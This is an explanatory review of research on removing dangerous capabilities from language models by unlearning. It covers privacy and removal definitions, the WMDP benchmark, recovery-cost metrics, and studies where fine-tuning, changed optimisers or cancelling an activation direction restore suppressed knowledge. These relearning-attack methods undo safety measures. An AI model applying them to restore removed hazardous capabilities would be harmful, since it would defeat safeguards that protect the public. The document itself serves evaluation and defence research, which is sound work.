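# Whether training after the fact can remove a capability that fine-tuning could restore

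## What removing a capability from a trained model could mean

Capability removal means trying to eliminate a skill or knowledge from a trained language model, such as how to modify a virus or break into a server, without damaging its other abilities. Developers want this because a language model learns from far more text than anyone can check, and some of what it learns is dangerous. But a model that has stopped showing a skill may need only a little more training to show it again.

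A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn the input into a prediction. At each step of training, a program runs a batch of text through the network, computes a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining is the long first phase, which starts from random weights and runs over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines some requests.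 Post-hoc training is the broader term for any training applied to a pretrained model to change or remove what it learned.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, where it can filter inputs and outputs and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and distinguishes them from "open source" models, whose developers also publish the training code and data. A developer can open a closed model later, but, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses, nobody can close an open one. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the earlier version. Casper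 and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not recall. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the people it is meant to stop can change.

Unlearning is post-hoc training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a model while keeping the rest. The developer assembles a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. One simple method trains the model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on the retain set. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model until the lost capability returns. The attacker may use the forget set itself or harmless text that does not overlap with it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats the second case separately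 and calls it benign relearning.

### Why "impossible to restore" cannot be the test

If removing a capability means that nobody can bring it back, then no capability can be removed from a network. The model first learned the skill starting from random numbers, and anyone with enough text and computing power can teach it the skill again. Casper and colleagues conclude that safeguards in open-weight models can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

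Still, the distinction is worth keeping. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives an example in which a model, after thirty steps of unlearning, produced "Tensor Law" instead of the book title *Le Petit Sultan*. After about thirty steps of relearning, it gave the right title word for word. The unlearning had therefore not made the model much like one that had never encountered the book.

So removal has to be a matter of degree, and the obvious measure is how much data, compute, tuning effort and expertise it takes to restore the capability. If a capability counted as removed whenever an attacker lacked those resources, "removed" would describe the attacker more than the model. The same weights would have lost the capability when a hobbyist downloads them and still have it when a government does. A measure that doesn't depend on the attacker is how the resources needed to restore the capability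 compare with those needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. This comparison still doesn't show whether restoring the capability takes enough resources to matter in practice.

### Three things "gone" can mean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model (100 million weights) on two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. The goal was to remove its Korean and keep its English, so Korean web pages served as the forget set and English ones as the retain set. Korean is harmless, and it is also much easier to tell apart from English than weapons virology is from ordinary virology, which makes this an easy test case.

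The developer might want only the behaviour to disappear, so that the model responds to a Korean sentence by answering in English, apologising or producing noise. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this targeted suppression and distinguish it from removing information from the model. Much of the field openly accepts suppression as the goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes unlearning algorithms as a way to suppress capabilities in high-risk domains, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the methods, presents suppression as the pragmatic choice because true erasure often means changing every weight and is hard to guarantee. Suppression may be enough for a closed model, since most users can only send it text, but the evidence that it has worked is thin because a behavioural test covers only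 the prompts that someone thought to try. With an open-weight model, an attacker can fine-tune the model without first searching for a prompt that works.

A stronger demand is that the information itself be gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give this an exact form. Take a fact that could have been otherwise, say that the Korean word for water is *mul*. Had Korean speakers used some other syllable, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights of the original model. The unlearning has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind would not be predictably different in the two cases. Write *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning. The condition is then

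*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At zero, someone who could read the weights perfectly would guess the word no better than someone who had never seen them.

The definition applies only to facts that cannot be worked out from other knowledge, as Deeb and Roger state. It would exclude the Korean word for "computer", *keompyuteo*, because a model that knows English and the Korean alphabet could work it out. The definition is also less clear for a skill, such as putting the verb at the end of the sentence, than for a list of facts. Nobody can calculate mutual information from a single set of weights, since it depends on how the weights would have differed if the facts had been different. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it indirectly, by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten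 facts and testing it on others that those facts do not reveal. For Korean, that would mean retraining the model on four fifths of a list of unrelated words and testing it on the last fifth. Any words it recovered from that last fifth would still have been in the weights after unlearning.

The remaining meaning of removal is that restoring the capability takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never developed it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the gold standard. In the Korean example, one would compare how much Korean text and computation the unlearned model and an English-only model of the same kind each need to reach a given fluency. The capability counts as removed if they need about the same amount, and as suppressed if the unlearned model needs far less.

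A model can meet one of these definitions of removal without meeting the others. It can refuse every Korean prompt with its whole Korean vocabulary intact. It can also keep the vocabulary and still be slow to retrain, because some methods work by making fine-tuning itself slow or difficult. Deeb and Roger distrust relearning time as a measure partly for that reason. Someone may later find a better way to fine-tune such a model, so a claim about how hard a capability is to relearn is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue on mathematical grounds in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning either. Comparing the model with one that never learned Korean can also mislead. If the developer's model knows Japanese, whose grammar is close to Korean,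 it might relearn Korean quickly, but so would a comparable model that knew Japanese and had never seen Korean. Korean would then count as removed under this comparison, even though an attacker could restore it within days.

### The older definition, from privacy

Interest in unlearning began with personal data rather than dangerous capabilities. Bogen and colleagues trace its appeal to policymakers back to about 2016 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, whose Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a customer asks a company to delete records it has used to train a model, scrapping the model seems excessive, and so does training a new one for every such request. Researchers therefore looked for a cheaper procedure with the same result as retraining. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) defines exact removal as arriving at the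 model that retraining from scratch would have produced.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning formally. Let *F* be the part of the training data to forget and *R* the rest. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights, and the definition compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training on *R* alone. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within some tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance in the weights or in the outputs, but the comparison is always with a model retrained without *F*.

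Their paper, written for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that much of what people call unlearning in language models does not meet this definition and should go by other names. Some methods make certain outputs less likely (suppression). Others scramble the network's internal activity on certain topics, overwrite one answer with another (editing), or train the model to decline. Filters that run beside the model do not change its weights. Yoon and colleagues do not think these methods worthless, but they object to how papers report the results. A falling score on questions about the forget set shows that the model no longer gives the answers, and papers treat this as evidence that the data no longer influences the model. They give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions in mathematics. If it can no longer reproduce those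 solutions but is still better at mathematics for having trained on them, it has not unlearned them.

That complaint is hard to dispute, and they would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if everyone added qualifiers tied to stated guarantees. But equivalence to retraining is a poor standard for removing dangerous capabilities, because the forget set is only a sample of the data that teaches the capability. In a deletion request, the listed records are the whole target. Ten thousand Korean web pages are a small part of what teaches a model Korean, so a model retrained from scratch without them, on a corpus that holds millions of others, will still read Korean. This result satisfies the privacy definition perfectly but is of no use to a developer trying to remove the capability. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes using "untraining" for removing the influence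 of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a concept, which should leave the model no better on those examples than one that never trained on any instance of the concept. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning for a related reason. Privacy requests concern identifiable pieces of data, whereas a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept.

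Somebody also has to decide where the concept ends, because no training set can determine that. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. The boundary is unclear even for Korean, since a grammar of Korean written in English, or song lyrics in Roman letters, might or might not count.

### The oracle model and the WMDP benchmark

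Whether the target is a list of records or a whole language, the comparison is with a model that was never trained on it. Lee and colleagues call this the oracle model, meaning one trained on the original pretraining data with everything directly related to the unwanted capability perfectly filtered out. For Korean, it is a model of the same design trained only on the billion English tokens. It provides a baseline for behaviour, since a model never trained on Korean would presumably not respond to Korean text with an apology, and for how much training it takes to learn the language.

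An oracle can still have some exposure to the capability it is meant to lack. Korean names and loanwords turn up on English pages, and excluding only "directly related" text leaves room for them. Researchers must also choose whether to replace the data they exclude. The English-only oracle was trained on half as much text as the bilingual model it is compared with. In a parallel set-up, where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division, Lee and colleagues replaced the excluded data with extra English text. Either choice is defensible, but it could explain part of a difference in relearning speed.

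An oracle is rarely available for a large model, because making one means paying for pretraining again. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a retraining study at smaller scale or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the unwanted data, provided that researchers state what the stand-in approximates. A developer who filters the data before the first training run is trying to make the released model itself an oracle. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an unlearned one, is meant to approximate the oracle after the original model has been trained.

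The usual test for the capabilities that people fear is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, with four options each. Because publishing questions about real weapons would help an attacker, the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and removed anything sensitive or under export control. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Researchers commonly pair WMDP with MMLU, a general examination across 57 subjects, to check that the model has kept the rest of its knowledge.

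WMDP questions have four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. Li and colleagues propose that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to chain the steps together. They were thinking mainly of closed models, where the provider unlearns the material before serving the model, so that a user who gets past its refusals still gets nothing useful. A low score shows much less about an open-weight model. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a measure of suppression, which is correct when the score is used alone. It gives some evidence about removal when researchers test the model again after a relearning attack and compare its score with an oracle's score after the same attack. Some of the questions draw on the same facts, however, so fine-tuning on one can teach the model the answer to another. Deeb and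 Roger made a version with less overlap before using the benchmark in this way.

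## Measuring removal by what it costs to restore the capability

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2025, sets a gold standard for removal that compares the cost of restoring a capability with the cost of creating it. DeepMind's researchers thought complete removal had so far been technically elusive. They preferred the broader term "capability suppression" to "unlearning" because they thought that even raising the cost of restoring a capability reduces risk, particularly for closed models. The standard does not specify whether to measure cost in money, computing time, documents or something else, or what level of performance counts as restoring a capability.

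### Recovery time

Rosati and colleagues give a definition precise enough to calculate with. The attacker has a dataset that teaches the capability and an attack protocol. The protocol specifies which weights the attack may change, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights), the size of each step and the way the attack samples its examples. Let *θ* be the released weights, *θ*ₜ the weights after *t* updates and *L* the average loss on the attacker's data. For a threshold *ε*, the recovery time under protocol *A* is

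*τ*(*θ*; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which E[*L*(*θ*ₜ)] ≤ *ε*,

where E averages over the randomness in the attack. If the loss never falls that low, the recovery time is infinite.

The recovery time for a family of attacks is that of the fastest attack in the family. A developer who reports that a particular attack took 500 updates has measured only that attack's recovery time, which is an upper limit on the family's.

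Rosati and colleagues count only updates. An attacker may also alter the weights before fine-tuning starts, and the compute used for that must be added separately to get a total. Rosati and colleagues allow testers to count only attacks that keep the model's other abilities within a stated tolerance. Without such a condition, an attack that restored the model's virology capability but ruined its English would count as a success.

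Their simplest example has one weight, *θ*, which is also the model's output, and a loss of ½(*θ* − *y*)², where *y* is the right answer. Each update with step size *γ* multiplies the distance to the answer by 1 − *γ*, and so multiplies the loss by (1 − *γ*)². From a starting loss *L*₀, the recovery time is

*τ* = ln(*L*₀/*ε*) / (−2 ln(1 − *γ*)), rounded up.

As an invented example of this formula, suppose the answer is 1 and a model that never saw it starts at 0, with a loss of 0.5. Reducing the loss to 0.005 takes 22 updates if the attacker uses a step size of 0.1, but 4 if the attacker uses 0.5, even though the model is the same.

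### The cost ratio

Dividing one cost by the other turns DeepMind's standard into a number:

*R* = cost of restoring the capability to the treated model / cost of teaching it to the oracle model.

Both models have to reach the same level of performance. A ratio near 1 meets the standard, and a ratio near 0 means suppression. The ratio is just DeepMind's sentence written as arithmetic, and DeepMind did not propose it as a metric. A similar published metric is the Anamnesis Index, described in the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024). It is based on relearn time, the number of passes through the forgotten data a model needs to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. An index near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and one far below 1 suggests that information remains. *Machine Unlearning* rates relearn time as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation.

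Suppose an oracle, a model that never learned virology, needs 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach a given score on virology questions. An unlearned model that needs 30 steps has a ratio of 0.03, so it still had nearly everything the attacker wanted. One that needs 900 steps has a ratio of 0.9, which is close enough to 1 that chance variation between training runs might explain the gap. One that needs 5,000 steps has a ratio of 5 and is harder to teach than the oracle. Missing knowledge cannot explain that difficulty, because the oracle lacks the knowledge too, so something else about the weights must be slowing the training. This effect is called tamper resistance, which is how much modification of its weights a model withstands before an unwanted capability returns.

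Some researchers aim for a ratio above 1. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a defence for models that do not yet have the unwanted knowledge. The developer trains a disposable copy on stand-in material and compares it with the original to find the parts of the network that learning would use. The developer then returns to the original weights and pushes those parts into a range where they pass on only weak gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. In the paper's experiments, models whose developers had only suppressed the unwanted answers still acquired the knowledge under later fine-tuning, though to a somewhat lower level.

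The ratio also depends on how much recovery the tester requires. In the one-weight example, an unlearned model that starts at 0.5, halfway to the answer, has a loss of 0.125. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches a loss of 0.05 in 5 updates and the oracle needs 11, so the ratio is 0.45. To reach a loss of 0.005, it needs 16 updates and the oracle needs 22, so the ratio is 0.73. The head start is six updates in both cases, but it is a smaller share of the oracle's total at the stricter threshold, so the same leftover knowledge looks more like removal.

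### What goes into an attacker's budget

Training steps are the easiest thing to count, but an attacker also has to find training data. The number of distinct examples measures that effort. The number of tokens measures how much text the model processes, including repeats, and together with the model's size it largely determines the computing bill. Training on 50 documents twenty times processes as much text as training once on 1,000 documents of the same length. Needing 1,000 documents instead of 50 hardly matters if they are ordinary web pages, but unpublished laboratory protocols may be harder to get than the processors.

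A model can therefore have a different ratio for each resource. In the invented example, suppose the unlearned model needed 900 steps but only 40 documents, while the oracle needed 1,000 steps and 2,000 documents. The ratio is 0.9 in steps and 0.02 in documents. A tester who counted only steps would conclude that the capability had been removed, even though an attacker with only 40 documents could restore it.

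Tuning effort is the work spent on runs that fail before one succeeds. An attacker who tries five learning rates (step sizes) with each of five optimisers has to do 25 runs, but the recovery time of the best attack includes only one of them. An expert who knows which settings usually work needs fewer runs. DeepMind's researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate the most that a model can do. They see no clear point at which to stop, because further effort always finds some improvement. They consider putting in more effort than a likely attacker would, but suspect that this is too conservative, and leave the right amount as an open question.

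In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's settings one at a time. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies whose facts a model cannot have learned elsewhere. Their oracle was a model trained on nine tenths of the biographies, and the unlearned models were meant to forget the remaining tenth. They measured forgetting by extraction strength, which is higher when a tester has to supply less of an answer before the model completes the rest word for word. It ranges from 0, when the model cannot complete the answer, to 1, when it needs no help.

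They compared three unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. RMU scrambles the network's internal activity on the forget set. NPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers. Their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), sets selected weights to zero. The standard attack was one training pass over the combined forget and retain sets.

Changing only the attack's learning rate could reverse the ranking. Before any attack, the RMU model scored 0.035, below the oracle's 0.060. After an attack with a learning rate of 0.000005, it scored 0.047, still the lowest of the four models. At a rate of 0.00001, it scored 0.461, by far the highest, while NPO scored 0.137 and FRP 0.120. At 0.0001, all three unlearned models finished near 0.13, but the attack had damaged the general abilities of every model, including the oracle.

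The choice of optimiser mattered even more. The RMU model stayed at 0.035 with plain stochastic gradient descent but rose to 0.597 at the same learning rate with Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight. Chen and colleagues judge that three of their five optimiser settings did not count as attacks, because they either recovered nothing or wrecked every model.

They therefore exclude any setting in which no model's score rises by at least 0.10. In the eight remaining settings, FRP always has the lowest score of the unlearned models after the attack. The rule is sensible, but which settings it excludes depends on which models are compared. The standard attack counts as effective because it raised RMU's score by 0.43. It raised NPO's by 0.05 and FRP's by 0.06, so researchers who tested only those two would have discarded the attack as too weak.

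A test can also miss a failed removal because of the data used in the attack. On the three-billion-weight version of Llama, another RMU model scored 0.034 before the attack, 0.058 after a pass over the retain set, 0.075 after a pass over the forget set and 0.810 after a pass over both. A developer who had tried either dataset alone would have seen a score close to that of the oracle, which scored 0.075 after the combined attack. The mixture may not explain the whole jump, because the forget set is a tenth of the data, so a pass over both sets contains about ten times as many steps as a pass over the forget set.

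Chen and colleagues also let the standard attack on the smaller model run for longer. The extraction strengths were:

| Passes over the data | Oracle | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

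These figures allow a rough ratio of each method's passes to the oracle's, although Chen and colleagues do not calculate one. The oracle takes ten passes to reach 0.365. RMU reaches that score within the first pass, a ratio below 0.1. NPO reaches it between the third and fifth passes, a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. FRP takes between five and ten passes, a ratio of 0.5 to 1, and probably nearer 0.5, since it had reached 0.318 after five.

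As in the one-weight example, a lower target lowers the ratio, which makes FRP's removal look weaker. The oracle takes five passes to reach 0.126 and FRP takes between one and two, a ratio of 0.2 to 0.4. Some of FRP's slowness may also come from damage, since before the attack it scored 0.405 on a combined measure of general usefulness, against 0.593 for the oracle.

### Predicting the cost, or fixing the budget

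Running all these attacks is expensive, so Chen and colleagues looked for a way to predict robustness from the weights alone. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap or FRAG, depends on where in the network the unlearning made its changes. For the weight *W*ᵢⱼ, which carries a signal from input *j* to output *i*, they compute its relative importance for the forget set,

*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × (signal at *j* on the forget set) / (signal at *j* on the retain set),

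with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Turning the fraction over gives *R*ᵢⱼ, the weight's relative importance for the retain set. If *D* holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*),

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how well two lists of numbers line up. A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and left the others alone.

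This should plausibly predict robustness, because fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the signal that enters it. If retain text sends almost no signal through a weight, training on that text hardly changes the weight, and the edit survives. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has the forget set, because that text sends signals through the edited weights again.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested the FRAG score against the combined attack. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount recovered was −0.78 (a higher score went with less recovery). An earlier predictor, the total distance that the weights had moved, had a correlation of −0.36. When they left out the models made with their own method, FRAG's correlation was −0.74. Computing FRAG takes 25 seconds for the one-billion-weight model, compared with about half an hour for their shortest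 attack.

The score is a limited measure of how hard it is to restore a capability. It separates methods that edit a small selection of weights from methods that change nearly all of them, but it ranks the second group only coarsely. Chen and colleagues also checked it only against recovery after one training pass at one learning rate, so a high score is weaker evidence about an attacker who trains for ten passes.

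Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, took the simpler approach of setting and stating one small training budget. TRIAGE mainly measures how much unlearning disturbs a model's internal handling of the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects and general text. To see how those disturbances relate to relearning, they attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Each attack made five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, which at four documents per step is about 65 steps, well under the 500-step limit. The attack trained only small matrices added to the layers that unlearning had changed, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can train all of it.

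Ataee and Triantafillou defend the small budget by arguing that a relearning attack is meant to require few resources. They accept that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claim only to show how the models rank at this budget. That ranking can't be assumed to hold at other budgets, since doubling the learning rate moved RMU from first place to last in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

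Because its budget is fixed, TRIAGE also measures something different from DeepMind's standard. It reports how much accuracy returns after a given amount of training, while DeepMind's standard compares how much training is needed for a given amount of recovery. Converting one measure to the other requires results at several budgets, as in the table above, and an oracle to compare them with.

### How scores mislead

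A model can recover little after an attack because the removal method barely changed it or because the method ruined it. Three of the methods in the TRIAGE evaluation changed accuracy on the hazardous questions by less than 1 per cent, and the attack then changed it by less than a percentage point. Three others cut that accuracy to the level of guessing but also ruined the model's general abilities, and the attack restored at most 1.2 points. For the five methods that altered the model and left it working, the attack restored between 5.9 and 30.2 points, so a ranking by lowest recovery alone would place the six failed methods above them.

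Chen and colleagues produced the same illusion deliberately by adding random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. The noisy model scored 0.562 on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, hardly below the untreated model's 0.583, and fell to 0.535 after fine-tuning on retain data. The same attack lowered the FRP version's score from 0.429 to 0.417. The noise had removed almost none of the capability, yet the noisy model looks more robust if judged only by the change in score. A recovery figure therefore means little without the score before the attack and a measure of general ability.

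The opposite error is to assume that a rising score means the capability is returning. On WMDP's four-option questions, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that scores 53.9 per cent would therefore know about 39 per cent of the answers, and more than a quarter of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

In August 2026 an independent researcher posted a small project on an online forum, checking whether a model's recovered answers were supported by its reasoning. It covered six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP's biology material by a different method. The original model scored 73.2 per cent and the RMU version 28.0. Cancelling one direction in the RMU version's internal activity, without any training, raised its score to 53.9. The researcher then had the model write out its reasoning on a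 sample of the questions where its answer had changed. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40 per cent of those cases. In 23 per cent the model picked the right option without support from its text, and in 37 per cent the text was incoherent or contradicted the choice. For a variant of RMU, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 47 per cent of cases.

Much of the incoherence came from the general damage that unlearning had done to the models, so it does not show that more than half the recovery was fake. Even on questions that the same models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, the reasoning was sound in only 60 to 63 per cent of cases. The samples were small, and the 40 to 47 per cent refers to cancelling a direction. For fine-tuning, the researcher made only a smaller, unblinded check, which showed a similar pattern.

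Fine-tuning gave the largest rise in the project. Training the RMU version on school mathematics problems raised its biology score from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, and this attack needed no biology documents. Another version, made with GradDiff, rose from 26.4 to 54.1, but its score on the general examination MMLU also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7. The fine-tuning had repaired a broken model, so the biology score alone does not show whether the model recovered biology or the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the target subject is also ambiguous because it may teach the answers afresh, so some researchers test only on facts that the attacker did not supply.

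### Whether a budget makes removal arbitrary

If removal is relative to a budget, a tester can apparently reach any conclusion by choosing the budget. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ten passes brought every unlearned model above 0.75, which suggests that no method removed anything. But one pass at the lowest learning rate left them all below 0.11, as if every method had succeeded.

The tester can answer this objection by running the same attacks on the oracle, a model that never saw the material. The oracle scored 0.365 after the ten passes and 0.062 after the weak attack. The ten-pass attack therefore does show a difference between the unlearned models and the oracle, but the weak attack shows very little about any of them, because it could hardly teach the oracle anything either. A budget large enough to teach every model perfectly would be just as uninformative. With the oracle as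 a fixed point of comparison, the verdict no longer depends simply on choosing a convenient budget.

The tester still has to choose the oracle. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model equivalent to one retrained without certain data must also lose any wanted abilities that came from those data. Developers usually try to keep such abilities. Suppose a model learned some of its ordinary virology from the hazardous papers, and unlearning left that knowledge in place. The model would then relearn the hazardous material faster than an oracle that never saw the papers could learn it, and its ratio would fall below 1 because of knowledge the developer meant to keep. The ratio would be higher if the oracle had learned the same ordinary virology from textbooks, because that oracle would be quicker to teach.

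The search for attacks can also distort the comparison. For both the oracle and the unlearned model, the measured amount of training is only an upper limit on what the model needs to gain the capability. If testers spend a month tuning attacks on the unlearned model but run the oracle once with default settings, the oracle will look harder to teach than it is, and the ratio will be too low. If they use default settings on both, a defence designed to resist those settings will score too well. Equal tuning effort on both models is the fairest rule, though it doesn't guarantee that testers find the fastest attack on either. Testers can't replace the search by measuring what the weights contain, because Rosati and colleagues prove that information content alone cannot guarantee a slow recovery.

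Even a perfectly measured ratio between the cost of restoring the capability and the cost of teaching it to the oracle doesn't show how large either cost is. If teaching the oracle costs fifty dollars, a ratio of 1 means an attacker can restore the capability for fifty dollars, so the removal offers no protection. If teaching the oracle costs ten million dollars, a ratio of 0.1 means the attacker must still spend a million, and whether that is enough protection depends on what real attackers can afford.

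## Why post-hoc training leaves the capability recoverable

All the unlearned models that Chen and colleagues attacked relearned the forgotten biographies faster than their oracle learned them. This is partly because the loss functions used for unlearning score a model's outputs, or its internal activity on particular text, and a model can score well while keeping the computation that produced the unwanted answers.

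### What the unlearning losses change

An unlearning step is an ordinary training step whose loss depends on both forget text and retain text. Unlearning methods differ mainly in that loss. Lee and colleagues chose three methods that represent the main approaches.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

loss = −(prediction loss on forget text) + *α* × (prediction loss on retain text).

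Because of the minus sign, the total falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget text. The number *α* sets how much the retain text counts. When *α* is zero, only the first term remains, which gives the older method of gradient ascent.

Nothing limits how wrong a model's predictions can become. In Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, 100 steps at the highest learning rate they tried raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English rose from 4.9 to 5.1. Guessing evenly across the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model did far worse on Korean than random guessing. This doesn't show that it had lost its ability in Korean, because it could reach the same loss by putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

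Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, aims for random guessing instead:

loss = (distance from even guessing on forget text) + (prediction loss on retain text).

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. With the same number of steps and learning rate, the loss on Korean rose to 12.4, so the model was spreading its guesses almost evenly over all possible tokens.

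RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next:

loss = (squared distance of forget-text activations from a random vector) + *α* × (squared distance of retain-text activations from their original values).

The developer applies this at chosen middle layers of the network. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the input is about viruses, and their usual signals when it is about other subjects.

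No term in any of these losses measures whether the model could still do the task. As an invented example, suppose that a model's score for the right Korean word is

*s*(*x*) = *k*(*x*) × (1 − *m* *d*(*x*)).

Here *k*(*x*) stands for everything the model learned to work out about Korean, *d*(*x*) is 1 for Korean text and 0 for English, and *m* is a single weight that starts at 0. Setting *m* to 1 silences the model on Korean. Erasing *k* would give the same outputs, and therefore the same forget loss. But *k* probably shares parts with the model's English, so changing it raises the retain loss. Changing *m* has no effect on English, so training would tend to change *m* instead. An attacker would then only have to move that one weight back, without learning *k* as an oracle would have to.

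Real networks are unlikely to contain such a neat switch. The example shows only that a network trained on these losses could hide the capability, and we need an experiment to find out whether this happens.

### Recovering facts the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger ran such an experiment with facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They divided the facts into five groups of 157, made a model unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain doesn't help a model date the release of Pac-Man, so the fine-tuning could uncover the answers in the fifth group but not teach them.

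Deeb and Roger mostly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Besides the years, they used questions from MMLU, regrouped into ten broad subjects so that one would reveal little about another, and 785 questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison included only models that had lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should remove a fact, not just one phrasing of it. For each model they tried six learning rates and reported the result from the one that recovered the most.

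Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the facts targeted for unlearning, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too helps account for any recovery that might come from familiarity with the questions.

Lucky guesses inflate that figure. If the original model scored 60 per cent, for instance, a rate of 88 per cent would still mean that the model had regained about four fifths of its accuracy above chance.

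The need to preserve other abilities can't fully explain why the capability stays recoverable. That need limits how much training can change the model, and in the invented example it favoured changing *m*. But when Deeb and Roger made RMU's unlearning so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge about the years in which events happened.

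They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it randomly generated birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied gradient difference only to the second half, which left the layers that held the birthdays untouched. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to withhold some and give others. Before retraining, its accuracy was 82 per cent on the birthdays it was supposed to keep and 35 per cent on those it was supposed to forget, which suggested that it had forgotten nearly all of them. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83 per cent.

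A failed attack is harder to interpret, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering four groups of facts might not uncover the fifth.

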